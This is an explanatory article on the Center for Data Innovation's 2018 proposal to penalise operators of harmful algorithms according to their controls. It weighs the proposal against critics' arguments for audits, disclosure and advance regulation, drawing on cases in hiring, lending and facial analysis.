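# Algorithmic accountability through penalties for harm: the Center for Data Innovation's 2018 proposal and its critics

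## What did New and Castro propose in 2018?

Banks, employers and courts use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and how long a sentence should be. These algorithms are computer procedures that take in facts about a person and return a score, a ranking or a decision. Some are short formulas with fixed weights. Others come from machine learning, in which a program extracts a pattern from thousands of past cases. By the late 2010s, people had two main complaints about such systems. One was bias, since a system built on past decisions can reproduce the prejudice in them. The other was opacity, since applicants, judges and sometimes the developers could not tell why a system had given a particular answer.

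In May 2018, Joshua New and Daniel Castro, two policy researchers in Washington, argued in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* that the agencies which already oversee lending, employment or vehicle safety should penalise organisations whose algorithms do serious harm, and should base the penalty on how carefully the organisation had acted. They granted that automation increases the potential harm, because a faulty algorithm can misjudge hundreds of loan applications a week, while a loan officer who makes mistakes handles only a handful. They also described a feedback loop in which a court that has sentenced black defendants more harshly adopts software built on its own records, and the software's recommendations then reinforce the judges' habits.

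New was a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, and Castro was its director. The Center is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), where Castro was also a vice president. ITIF describes itself as an independent, nonpartisan research institute, founded in 2006, with corporations and charitable foundations among its supporters. In July 2026, ITIF's *Our Supporters* listed Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Uber among the donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The list does not establish who funded ITIF in 2018, but companies that build and deploy algorithms have a stake in how governments regulate them.

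### The answers they turned down

In 2018, the most common proposal for holding algorithms accountable was disclosure, which New and Castro divided into transparency and explainability. They used transparency to mean disclosing an algorithm's code, its data or both, and explainability to mean making its reasoning understandable to the people who use it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, wanted transparency for every decision based on AI. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect the same week New and Castro's report was published, gave people a right to "meaningful information" about certain automated decisions. New and Castro objected, among other things, that such general mandates hold machines to a standard nobody applies to people and push organisations to use less accurate systems.

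Other reformers wanted a single regulator for all algorithms. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had proposed a National Algorithm Safety Board to audit, monitor and license them, and the lawyer Andrew Tutt had proposed an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, with trials before an algorithm reached the market. New and Castro replied that harm in consumer finance differs from harm in health care, which is why governments have separate agencies for them, and that the United States had managed the growth of the internet without a federal internet agency. They conceded that many agencies lacked people who understood the technology, but said a new agency would have the same trouble hiring. That is a fair point, but it is also an objection to their own plan, which needs many agencies to find specialists rather than one. They therefore asked legislators to pay for the extra staff.

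New and Castro were more critical of statements of principle, such as a speech by the British prime minister Theresa May and a European ethics group's call for AI to serve the "global social and environmental good". They said such statements leave open who picks the values and how to weigh them against each other, so a regulator has nothing to enforce.

Of the options New and Castro considered, doing nothing was closest to their instincts, but they rejected it. They argued that the market corrects bad algorithms in most cases, since a bank that turns away good borrowers, for example, loses money. They named three situations where this fails. First, the harm may fall on somebody else, as when a biased parole system keeps people in prison with little consequence for the court. Second, the incentives may exist but the possible harm is too serious to rely on them, as with self-driving cars. Third,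 a harm may go unnoticed and not clearly break any law, as when an online jobs board's advertising algorithm ignores race but relies on zip codes, and so shows openings mostly to people of one race.

### What an accountable system has

New and Castro call an algorithmic system accountable when it has controls that let its operator verify that the system works as intended, and identify and rectify harmful outcomes. The operator is the organisation that deploys the algorithm, such as a company that uses it to vet job applications or a government agency that uses it to screen travellers at a border.

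New and Castro list four kinds of control for checking that a system works as intended. The first is transparency, in a limited role. A court that buys a simple risk-scoring formula can judge whether the variables and their weights are appropriate, and a business without the expertise can show the code to an outside auditor bound by a nondisclosure agreement. Explainability would be the most direct check, provided that somebody can verify the explanation, but New and Castro thought it technically immature. Confidence measures are the system's estimates of how likely each output is to be correct. A bank might automatically block a card payment only if the estimated probability of fraud is above some threshold, and send a payment scored at 80 percent to a member of staff. This helps only if the estimates match how often the system is right. Procedural regularity means applying the same process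 in every case. New and Castro took the idea from the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, who pointed out that cryptographic techniques can prove that an organisation used one process throughout without revealing it.

None of this would show that a system is harmless, so New and Castro propose another set of controls for finding and correcting harm. An impact assessment studies a system's likely effects before use or its actual effects afterwards. They suggest that the Department of Veterans Affairs could assess a mental-health diagnostic tool before adopting it and again after a year. Error analysis separates careless coding mistakes, systematic errors built into the model and random errors, and estimates when and why the systematic errors occur. Bias testing, which they mention only briefly, looks for errors that affect one group more than others.

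An operator may pick whichever of these suit the case, though New and Castro expected most operators to need several. Operators don't have to file anything or seek approval beforehand. Because of that flexibility, they can't be sure in advance how much is enough. New and Castro acknowledge that the standard is "open to interpretation" and will shift with technology and social norms.

New and Castro placed responsibility on operators, who choose where to use an algorithm and what to do with its output, rather than on developers, who build it. A company that does both is an operator too. In their view, a biased algorithm that nobody has used has hurt nobody, much as the law lets people hold a prejudice but not refuse someone a job because of it. They expected competition to push developers to build in safeguards. At the report's launch, New said that a developer who left out the necessary controls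 "could quickly lose market share to a competitor," as The Next Platform's *Making AI Users Accountable For Their Algorithms* recounts. That assumes buyers can tell a well-controlled product from a poor one, which supporters of audits dispute.

### From injury to penalty

The centre of the proposal is a flowchart for regulators. New's launch slides of the same title (2018) lay it out as a short series of questions:

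1. Was there unfair consumer injury? If not, there is no penalty.
2. If so, did the operator have sufficient controls to verify that its algorithm worked as intended?
3. Whatever the answer, did the operator identify and rectify harmful outcomes?

An operator that passes on both controls and correction gets a low penalty or none, and one that fails on both gets a high penalty. The slide has three penalty levels for four possible results, so an operator that passes on one and fails on the other presumably gets the medium penalty, whichever one it fails. The report's text covers controls and correction in the same order as the slide. It doesn't specify fines for each level, but it recommends that an operator that fails the standard and causes significant harm face the most severe sanctions appropriate to that harm.

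The burden of proof is on the operator, because the regulator examines whether it "can demonstrate" that it had controls. An operator that did everything right but kept no records would have trouble meeting that standard.

New and Castro adapted the scheme from a sliding scale for regulators that Castro and Alan McQuinn had proposed in *How and When Regulators Should Intervene* (2015), which used Amazon, Google, Path and Uber as case studies. ITIF's *New Report Shows How to Tell Mountains from Mole Hills* (2015) divides companies' actions into four kinds by intent and harm. A harmless mistake brings no penalty. An unintended act that does real harm brings a modest penalty, as does a deliberate infraction that harms nobody. A company that acts with intent, "including negligence", and hurts consumers faces a significant penalty.

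The 2018 version changes this in two ways. First, New and Castro use the operator's controls as evidence of intent, because regulators can seldom observe intent directly, especially when software made the decision. Thorough controls suggest that the operator was neither malicious nor negligent. Second, penalties now require harm. Under the flowchart, a deliberate infraction that harms nobody draws no penalty, whereas the 2015 scale would have imposed a modest one.

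Because the flowchart uses controls as a stand-in for intent, it handles deliberate discrimination awkwardly. Suppose a lender wants to exclude a minority and checks scrupulously that its algorithm does so. The lender has excellent controls for verifying that the system works as intended, so the flowchart, followed literally, would give it a medium penalty for failing to correct the harm. The chart has no branch for intentional harm, though New and Castro plainly did not want this result. They say elsewhere that regulators should punish such harm more severely and that existing discrimination law covers it.

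New and Castro also borrow from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. They say that if an operator acts in good faith and takes every reasonable precaution but still causes harm, the regulator should weigh the harm against the algorithm's benefits before deciding on any sanction. They cite the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness as precedent. Under that statement, the FTC treats an injury as unfair only if it is substantial, if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it, and if consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. A small harm to many people can count as substantial, but hurt feelings ordinarily do not. Congress wrote these principles into law in 1994.

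The FTC precedent fits the proposal less closely than New and Castro suggest. Under the FTC's 1980 statement, a practice whose benefits exceed its harms is not unfair, whereas New and Castro describe the FTC as declining to pursue an unfair practice when its benefits exceed its harms. If "unfair consumer injury" on the flowchart has the FTC's meaning, the regulator has already counted the benefits at the first question, and counting them again at the end would favour the operator twice. New and Castro also added the question of how careful the business was, which is not part of the FTC's three tests.

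### A hiring tool, worked through

In a hypothetical case, a company uses software to screen job applicants. The software advances 300 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group (30%) and 180 of 1,000 from another (18%). The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.6. American employment regulators have long used a four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. To reach 0.8, the software would have had to advance 240 people from the second group, 60 more than it did.

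The ratio alone does not prove a violation. Under the legal theory of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even when nobody meant it to. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary. If this employer cannot, because the gap comes from a preference for certain zip codes unrelated to the work, there is both an injury and a breach of law, and the penalty depends on what else the employer did.

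| | Checks that the tool works as intended | Response to harm | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | Tries the tool on past applications, logs every score, sends uncertain cases to a recruiter | Compares pass rates monthly, finds the gap, removes zip codes, reconsiders the people it rejected | Low or none |
| Employer 2 | The same | Never compares the groups | Medium |
| Employer 3 | None; switches the tool on as delivered | Finds the gap after complaints and makes the same repair | Medium |
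| Employer 4 | None | None | High |

Employer 2 illustrates why New and Castro wanted both kinds of control. Its software consistently does what the company set it to do and keeps a full log, but the ratio is still 0.6. Only comparing outcomes between groups reveals the problem. An employer that wants the lowest penalty therefore has a reason to make such comparisons, even though no rule requires them.

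Under New and Castro's approach, the regulator would still have to weigh harm against benefit for Employer 1. It might set the rejected applicants' lost chances against faster and cheaper hiring and impose no sanction, even though the breach would stand. This test is looser than the one in discrimination law, where the employer has to justify the practice itself and cannot simply point to a favourable overall balance.

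### What the proposal is, and where it stops

In comments to the FTC three months later, the Center for Data Innovation (2018) summed up the idea as "holding these companies accountable for outcomes". The phrase is a little misleading, because the regulator would open an inquiry after a bad outcome but base the penalty largely on the company's conduct. Under strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, all four employers would be liable to the applicants they had wrongly turned away. New and Castro also create no new right for those applicants to sue. They expect ordinary tort law to keep a background role, but in their scheme a regulator brings the case and imposes the sanction.

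Where market pressure is weak and the stakes are high, New and Castro also accept specific requirements that apply before harm occurs. They endorse an argument by Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, another Washington think tank, that algorithms that influence judicial decisions should be open-source because openness is central to the justice system. They say public agencies should have to conduct, and perhaps publish, impact assessments for algorithms used in weighty decisions such as those about welfare entitlements.

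New and Castro also leave existing duties in place. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down, and a lender whose algorithm cannot supply the reason is, in their words, "in clear violation of the law." They therefore accept what amounts to an explainability mandate for credit but oppose extending it to everything else, a position the Center for Data Innovation (2019) repeated to the FTC the following February.

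New and Castro see no need for a regulator to oversee many low-stakes algorithms. If a dating app suggests poor matches or a shop recommends the wrong shoes, users will leave.

The remedy New and Castro propose is narrower than the problem they describe. One of their three reasons for not leaving matters to the market was that algorithms can do harm without clearly breaking the law, but the report presents its penalty procedure as a way to punish operators who "violate existing laws or regulations" and cause significant harm. The slide's opening question, about unfair consumer injury, is broader, because an unfair injury to consumers is itself unlawful under the FTC's statute. The Regulatory Review's *Fighting Discrimination from Unfair Algorithms* (2023) later argued that the FTC has substantial power to challenge discriminatory algorithms on that basis. The difference is small when a regulator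 has such a broad statute, but a regulator that enforces only specific prohibitions cannot penalize a harmful but lawful algorithm.

New and Castro suggest that when an algorithm causes harm but its operator has broken no law, regulators could publish recommendations, as federal investigators do after a plane crash even when they find that nobody broke a rule. In March 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Arizona outside a crosswalk, and it was unclear whether the company was legally at fault. Operators would have a reason to follow the recommendations, because doing so would help show that they were identifying and correcting harm if a regulator examined them later.

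In *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?*, a friendly review for the Niskanen Center, Stapp (2018) praised the flowchart but pointed out that it applies only after someone has established an injury. Stapp suggested that regulators and industry also work out good practice in advance. The aviation model has the same problem. Everyone can see a plane crash, but by New and Castro's own account, the public, the regulator and even the company running the jobs board may not notice its skewed advertising, in which case nobody would know to investigate.

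## Why did they oppose general transparency and explainability mandates?

New and Castro argued against compulsory disclosure at greater length than against any other rival proposal, even though it is the obvious way to expose hidden harms like the jobs board's. They raised eight objections, all to blanket mandates, but accepted disclosure in particular fields such as sentencing. Several of the objections are strong against publishing source code but weak against milder measures.

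### A standard nobody applies to people

New and Castro first objected that mandates hold algorithms to a stricter standard than people. Taxi drivers pass over passengers because of their race, and employers discard applications from people with African-American-sounding names. Yet the law does not require drivers to report why they failed to stop, or employers to publish notes on every résumé. New and Castro argued that if a decision is important enough to need an explanation, it needs one whether a person or a program makes it. A company can also escape a rule that covers only algorithms by handing the decision back to its staff.

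They added that the mandates duplicate existing law, since a lender must already explain a refusal whether or not it uses software. The duplication is only partial because, as they acknowledged, the General Data Protection Regulation covers all algorithmic decisions with legal or significant consequences, including many in fields where no earlier law required reasons.

This is a good argument against singling out algorithms, but not against requiring reasons for important decisions in general. A legislature could require employers to give reasons for their decisions, as lenders already must, without mentioning software.

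New and Castro conceded, though, that algorithms can make mistakes on a larger scale than people. A program can also repeat the same mistake at every firm that uses it, whereas loan officers differ in their prejudices, so an applicant rejected by one may do better with another. In comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, the Center for Data Innovation (2023) reported that more than 700 companies, including over 30 percent of the Fortune 100, relied on a single vendor's tools to screen résumés.

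The Center cited research by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan on this "algorithmic monoculture". They found that firms sharing one ranking of candidates can make more errors overall than firms using separate rankings, even if the shared ranking is more accurate. The Center took this as a reason not to rush into rules for individual companies, since no company can fix the problem alone. The finding seems at least as good a reason for regulators to find out which companies use which tool.

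### What outsiders can learn from code

New and Castro also doubted that publishing code would tell anyone much. After the discussion site Reddit disclosed part of the algorithm that ranks its posts, expert programmers disagreed sharply in public about what the code did, according to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014).

Machine learning makes the problem worse. Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained a system called Deep Patient on hundreds of variables from the records of 700,000 patients. It predicted a wide range of diseases substantially better than other methods, but its developers did not know how, and New and Castro doubted that a third party would know either. They also cited a warning from the UK's Government Office for Science that publishing code does not prove that an organisation used it for a particular decision.

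Sandvig and colleagues were just as sceptical about reading code. They pointed out that a discriminatory program won't contain a line telling it to reject everyone who isn't white, and that a harmful pattern may appear only when an algorithm runs on particular data. But they concluded that researchers should test what algorithms do, a conclusion New and Castro left out when they quoted the Reddit passage. The people arguing about Reddit's formula had also resorted to feeding it data and checking the output.

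They based their approach on the audit study, which US government economists developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a typical version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and compare the replies. They don't need to know what the employer was thinking. A hospital could test Deep Patient in a similar way, by comparing its predictions with later diagnoses, separately for men and women, without knowing how the network reached them.

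Getting access is difficult. Sandvig and colleagues considered collecting results automatically and using software that poses as users, but both risked breaking the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or a platform's terms of service. They preferred to pay large numbers of people to act as testers. That works for a search engine, which anyone can use, but not for a bank's internal credit model. Even so, Urman et al. (2024) observe in a follow-up to Sandvig's work that there is often no other way to document discrimination reliably.

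### Who was asking for what

New and Castro presented the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) as the extreme case, and they had grounds to do so on source code. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2014), written for a White House review of big data, the group endorsed a demand that "the algorithms employed in big data should be made available to the public." The demand came from a coalition of 22 groups, according to Consumer Watchdog, another advocacy organisation. But the coalition's list of demands also included independent oversight of algorithms and remedies for people they treated unfairly, and EPIC wrote that transparency alone was not enough.

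EPIC's 2018 requests varied in scope. In June, EPIC (2018) asked Congress to require disclosure of the "logic" of algorithms that profile individuals, particularly in government systems. In August, EPIC (2018) asked the FTC to seek legislative authority for algorithmic transparency and to make public the Universal Tennis Rating, a proprietary algorithm that scores young athletes.

New and Castro went too far when they said that "many in this camp" wanted source code open to public scrutiny for any system that makes automated decisions. They themselves mentioned one proposal for something like a nutrition label and another that would only require companies to say whether a person or an algorithm made a decision. The difficulty of interpreting a neural network is not an objection to either proposal.

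The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, had published a different kind of plan a month earlier. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, proposed that before a public agency adopts an automated system it should:

1. publish its definition of an automated decision system, and describe the system's purpose, reach and timetable;
2. assess the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and say how it would deal with them;
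3. plan how outside researchers will get access after deployment, for example within six months;
4. take public comments, and give people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment.

Reisman and colleagues expected that researchers could study many systems without source code, using their inputs, outputs and some simple information about the algorithm. Agencies would often have to hand over training data or a record of past decisions. They were also cautious about individual explanations, noting that an explanation of one police stop in New York would not have revealed that over 80 percent of the people stopped under the city's stop-and-frisk policy were Black or Latino men.

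New and Castro cited this framework favourably and also wanted public agencies to produce assessments, so they disagreed fairly little with AI Now about government. They did not extend the requirement to private companies in general, because they expected competition to reduce the need for it there.

### Trade secrets and gaming

New and Castro argued that if companies had to publish their algorithms, competitors could copy them and firms would invest less in developing them. Copyright might protect a company in the United States but not in China. They accused the law professor Frank Pasquale of dismissing this concern without considering it. But according to Sandvig and colleagues, Pasquale had proposed in 2010 that companies disclose algorithms only to expert third parties, who would keep them confidential. That addresses most of the objection, and it resembles the confidential code audits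 that New and Castro themselves suggested.

Reisman and colleagues, by contrast, thought a vendor might have a legitimate secret in the core of its system, but hardly in the system's existence, its purpose or the results of an agency's assessment. They wanted contracts to make vendors waive secrecy over tests of performance and disparate impact, and they thought agencies should not buy from a vendor that refused.

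New and Castro also worried that people who know how an algorithm works can manipulate it. Their main example was Google's PageRank. They said it ranked pages by factors such as meta tags and keywords, so site owners could raise their rankings by filling pages with hidden text. Stapp thought this example refuted the idea that transparency would do companies little harm, and the Center repeated the example to the FTC in 2019.

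The description is wrong. PageRank scores a page by the links that point to it. Each page passes on its own score, split among the pages it links to, so a link from a prominent page with few other links adds the most. Stuffing a page with keywords doesn't change its PageRank, although it could affect other parts of a search engine's ranking.

The correct history still supports the point about gaming, because site owners learned to buy links and build networks of pages that linked to one another. It gives less support to the point about trade secrets, because Google's founders described PageRank in academic papers in 1998 and the company still came to dominate search, though a patent protected the method and Google kept many later additions secret.

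Reddit would have been a better example. Sandvig and colleagues explain that it published most of its code but withheld the "vote fuzzing" code, which hinders automated spam accounts. A company can therefore disclose a lot while withholding what an attacker needs. The danger of disclosure also depends on what the algorithm is used for. For example, a borrower who starts paying on time after learning that late payments lower a credit score has not cheated the lender.

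New and Castro also applied the gaming argument to politics. The German chancellor Angela Merkel had said that opaque algorithms distort people's view of the world. New and Castro replied that disclosure would make it easier to flood platforms with misleading content. This is plausible if a platform publishes its full ranking formula, but much less so if it lets a few researchers test the results.

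### Does an explanation cost accuracy?

New and Castro objected to explainability mandates in particular because accurate systems tend to be complex, and complex systems are hard to explain. They quoted the data scientists Max Kuhn and Kjell Johnson, who wrote that the most powerful predictive models are "usually the least interpretable." A general mandate would therefore push operators towards less effective AI. Making a self-driving car even slightly worse at telling a pedestrian from a picture on a billboard could be deadly.

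In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should build models that people can follow from the start, rather than explain black-box models afterwards. She gave examples from criminal justice, health care and computer vision. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson doubted that high-stakes decisions ever require a black-box model. They wrote that the field grew up around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

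They also counted a model as a black box if it was either too complicated to understand or proprietary. These are separate problems. When a company keeps a short formula secret, disclosing it doesn't make it less accurate.

The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability probably depends on the data. A credit file contains a modest number of items that are meaningful on their own, such as debts and missed payments, and a well-built simple model can often predict about as well from them as a complex one. Complex networks have had a much clearer advantage with photographs, which consist of millions of numbers that mean little individually. New and Castro's example of a self-driving car therefore supports their argument well, but it is a poor guide to lending or parole. Rudin and Carlson's claim is also very broad, and a developer cannot know that an equally accurate interpretable model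 exists until somebody has built one.

Even where a simpler model is less accurate, its explanations can make the final decisions more accurate by helping people correct errors. Suppose a complex model gets 1,000 of 10,000 loan applications wrong and provides no reasons, while a simpler one gets 1,100 wrong but provides reasons. If 200 of the simpler model's mistakes come from false entries in credit files, and the applicants notice and correct them, 900 wrong decisions remain. With only 50 corrections, 1,050 would remain, still more than with the complex model. These numbers are invented, and a regulator would need real ones to choose between the two models.

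Rudin's position also gives little support to explainability mandates. She opposed explaining black boxes after the fact because she expected it to perpetuate bad practice and possibly cause catastrophic harm. Such an explanation is usually a simplified account of a more complicated calculation, and it can be wrong. The reasons a chatbot gives for its answers have the same weakness, because they are further output from the model and may not match what produced the answer. A law that merely required an explanation could therefore result in one that was plausible but false.

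The Center for Data Innovation (2019) later gave the FTC survey evidence that people care more about accuracy than explanations. Only 25 percent of the American internet users it surveyed agreed that it was more important for a medical app to explain its diagnosis than to be correct. But the question posed a lopsided choice, and the answers don't measure how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation.

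In 2023 the Center cited an experiment in which 327 participants judged systems for detecting offensive tweets. Participants generally put more trust in more accurate systems, and adding any explanation to a highly accurate system reduced their trust in it. But trust is a poor measure of an explanation's value, since explanations are partly meant to help people notice when they shouldn't trust a result.

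Some computer scientists supported a position close to New and Castro's. Principles from the Association for Computing Machinery, which American Scientist (2017) printed, hold institutions responsible for their algorithms' decisions even if the institutions cannot explain those decisions in detail. The principles encourage explanations, especially in public policy, but do not require them.

### Whether the market already does the job

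Most of these objections rest on New and Castro's belief that operators usually have good reasons of their own to fix bad algorithms. They wrote that if a company learned that its hiring software was racially biased and shared the fact, nobody else would buy it. Much of this argument depends on the company discovering the bias and being willing to disclose it.

Raji and Buolamwini came close to testing it in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). In an earlier audit, Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had used photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries to test commercial products that guess a person's gender from their face. They named the companies, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Face++, and showed that all three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through those companies' updated products and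 through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, follow-up | Overall error, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
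| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. No regulator had fined them, so this is good evidence for New and Castro's view that reputation and competition can improve a product quickly. But the companies had already been selling products with these flaws, and Amazon and Kairos were still selling products with error rates similar to those in the first audit. The pressure seems to have depended on someone publishing the results and naming the companies.

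The comparison is limited because the auditors did not choose at random which companies to name, and there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos to show whether they had improved too. The named companies might also have already been planning upgrades, or have tuned their products to a test they now knew about. Still, the auditors could test these products without seeing any source code because anyone could submit a photograph to them. This is rarely true of the software that an employer or a lender uses internally.

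The market can also reward bias. Sandvig and colleagues describe SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system, which travel agents used. Agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so the airline put its own flights there, even when they were longer and more expensive. Its president told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. Travel agents and competitors noticed the bias, and in 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. This was a transparency mandate, but it was also the kind of narrow rule from a sectoral regulator that New and Castro were willing to accept.

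### What the Center said later

The Center repeated its 2018 position more bluntly in its 2019 comments to the FTC. It wrote that being a black box is not a disadvantage unless the context calls for an explanation, because the complexity that makes a system opaque also lets it solve hard problems. In the Center's view, any algorithm could be acceptable if its operator had the controls that New and Castro described.

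In 2023 the Center told the NTIA that auditors should not expect every decision to be explainable and should concentrate on the parts of a model most likely to cause harmful errors. It based this advice on a paper by Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess, who found that the best audit examines what drives particular kinds of misprediction rather than the average prediction. The Center also acknowledged that explanations can reveal when a model relies on accidental patterns in its training data.

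The Center thought audits were better suited to measuring a system's errors than its fairness, because fairness has no single measure. It imagined two housing authorities with error-free systems for allocating aid. One tries to minimise the number of families who face eviction. The other gives as much help as possible to the family at greatest risk, then moves on to the next until the money runs out. The two systems would help different people, and no audit could establish which was fairer. This is a sound objection to a single pass mark for fairness, but it is also a reason for each authority to publish the goal it chose, so that residents know about the choice and can dispute it.

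The Center came close to accepting this in its account of Boston's school buses. In 2018, MIT researchers built an algorithm for the city that would have cut 50 of 650 buses, saved $5 million and given a majority of students in every ethnic group a desirable start time. Parents protested the abrupt changes to their schedules, and the district dropped the plan. The Center concluded that communities may reject even a beneficial system if officials do not explain why they are using it or give people enough recourse.

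## What do supporters of audits and disclosure say the proposal leaves out?

The main complaint against New and Castro's plan is that regulators cannot penalise harm that nobody notices. Boston's parents could object to the new bus schedules because everyone could read them, but people whom an algorithm turns down for a loan or a job usually have nothing like that to look at. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution responded to New and Castro directly at the report's launch, as did Stapp in his friendly review. Most other critics were writing about penalties after harm in general, and some of the economics is decades older than the report.

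### Who would notice?

In the hypothetical hiring case, the software rejected 820 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 700 of 1,000 from the other. If the groups were equally qualified, about 120 of the 820 were rejected because the software preferred certain zip codes. None of the 820 could tell whether they were among those 120.

People might not even know that an algorithm made a decision about them, as Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) point out in *A relationship and not a thing*. The paper describes a test that German journalists ran on software that scored job candidates' personalities from video interviews. Adding a bookcase to the background changed the scores significantly. The journalists learned this by submitting altered versions of the same video, but a real candidate records only one video and has no other score to compare with the result.

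A candidate who did suspect something would have trouble proving it. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, lists the obstacles. The victim has to show that the system caused the harm, although its rules are complicated and usually secret. Fault and intent are harder to prove when no person made the decision, and American courts have not typically treated training on biased data as evidence of intent. Expert analysis can also cost so much that only well-funded or obvious cases are worth bringing. To ease these problems, the European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence and, in some cases, presume that a proven fault had caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission later withdrew the proposal.

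New and Castro have a partial answer, because in their scheme the applicant doesn't have to prove anything. A regulator brings the case, and the operator has to demonstrate its controls. But the regulator still has to find the injury, and Cohen, Edwards and colleagues argue in *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (2026) that American agencies are badly equipped to do so. They say federal agencies largely lack the authority to monitor how digital systems work, and no law explicitly empowers them to demand all the technical and organisational records they need. An agency may therefore suspect harm but lack the evidence to prove it at trial, or even to win a meaningful settlement.

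Cohen and her three co-authors, who wrote the paper at Georgetown University, want Congress to make all but the smallest companies keep what they call "diff maps". These would record how a management policy became working code, who made each choice, and where the code departed from the policy. An investigator could then start from records the company made before anyone complained.

The Georgetown paper also points out that the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. The agency would need new powers to use the flowchart in such cases, as well as the extra staff New and Castro asked for. Cohen and colleagues do not estimate how much unlawful conduct agencies miss, and undetected violations would be hard to count.

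### How large would the penalty have to be?

If a company expects to pay a penalty F with probability p, its expected cost is p × F, so the penalty has to be H ÷ p to match a harm H. Suppose a faulty algorithm does $1 million of harm and regulators detect such harm one time in ten. The penalty then has to be $10 million, or $50 million if they detect it only one time in fifty.

Suppose the company could prevent the harm by comparing outcomes between groups every month, at a total cost of $150,000. The comparisons are clearly worthwhile for society. But if the penalty is $1 million and the chance of detection is one in ten, they save the company only $100,000 in expected penalties, so it is better off financially without them. With a $10 million penalty, the expected saving would be $1 million.

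New and Castro recommended sanctions appropriate to the harm, which suggests that a company that did $1 million of harm should be fined closer to $1 million than $10 million. A regulator following their flowchart could still multiply the fine, but it would be awkward to fine one company ten times the harm it did because nine others did the same thing and were not caught.

Metcalf and colleagues argue that companies also have a perverse incentive not to look for problems, since courts can hold them liable for ignoring dangers they knew about. New and Castro's scheme counters this incentive by lowering the penalty for an operator that finds and corrects harm. That is one of its better features, but a lower penalty means little to a company that does not expect an investigation. Cohen and colleagues think it is currently rational for companies to bet that they will escape scrutiny.

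### Before harm or after it?

The standard account of when to rely on liability and when to regulate in advance is the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). It identifies four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and how much each system costs to run. Shavell was comparing regulation with lawsuits, while New and Castro rely on penalties from a regulator, but the same considerations apply. For a lender's algorithm, some of them favor penalties after harm and others favor regulation in advance.

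The lender knows its model, its customers and the cost of each possible repair much better than an agency does. This favours penalties after harm, because they let the lender choose the repair. But a lender that does not record applicants' race may know little about how its model treats different races. O'Shaughnessy notes that federal regulators require some mortgage lenders to collect demographic data so that the regulators can monitor discrimination. A regulator comparing many of these lenders may spot a pattern that an individual lender has missed.

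A large bank can pay for most of the harm its software might do, but a start-up may not be able to. Suppose a start-up's software does $1 million of harm and the chance of detection is one in ten. A $10 million penalty would make the expected cost equal to the harm, but if the start-up has only $3 million, its expected cost is $300,000. Raising penalties to make up for poor detection therefore stops working once they exceed what the company owns.

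The strongest reason to regulate lenders in advance is that they might not be sued for harm they cause. A lender must give a rejected applicant reasons, but those reasons do not reveal a pattern across thousands of applications.

Shavell (2012) showed in a later model that a negligence rule is cheaper to enforce than regulation, because the authorities examine a company's conduct only after harm has occurred. This also lets them examine it in more detail. A regulator using New and Castro's flowchart would spend little on lenders whose algorithms had harmed nobody.

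Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* argues for combining the two. Regulators do not know enough to set ideal rules, and liability deters too little when injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Either could work better than the other, but using both is generally better than using one alone.

*In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (Galle, 2015) argued that penalties after harm carry significant and sometimes prohibitive social costs, especially when limited-liability companies cause the harm. The law professor Kyle Logue replied in *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (2016) that a regulator acting in advance has to predict how much harm will occur, to whom and when, while one acting afterwards mostly has to measure it. A company that must pay for the harm it causes can also look for the cheapest way to prevent it, whereas a regulator that orders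 a particular technology has to know the costs and benefits of every alternative.

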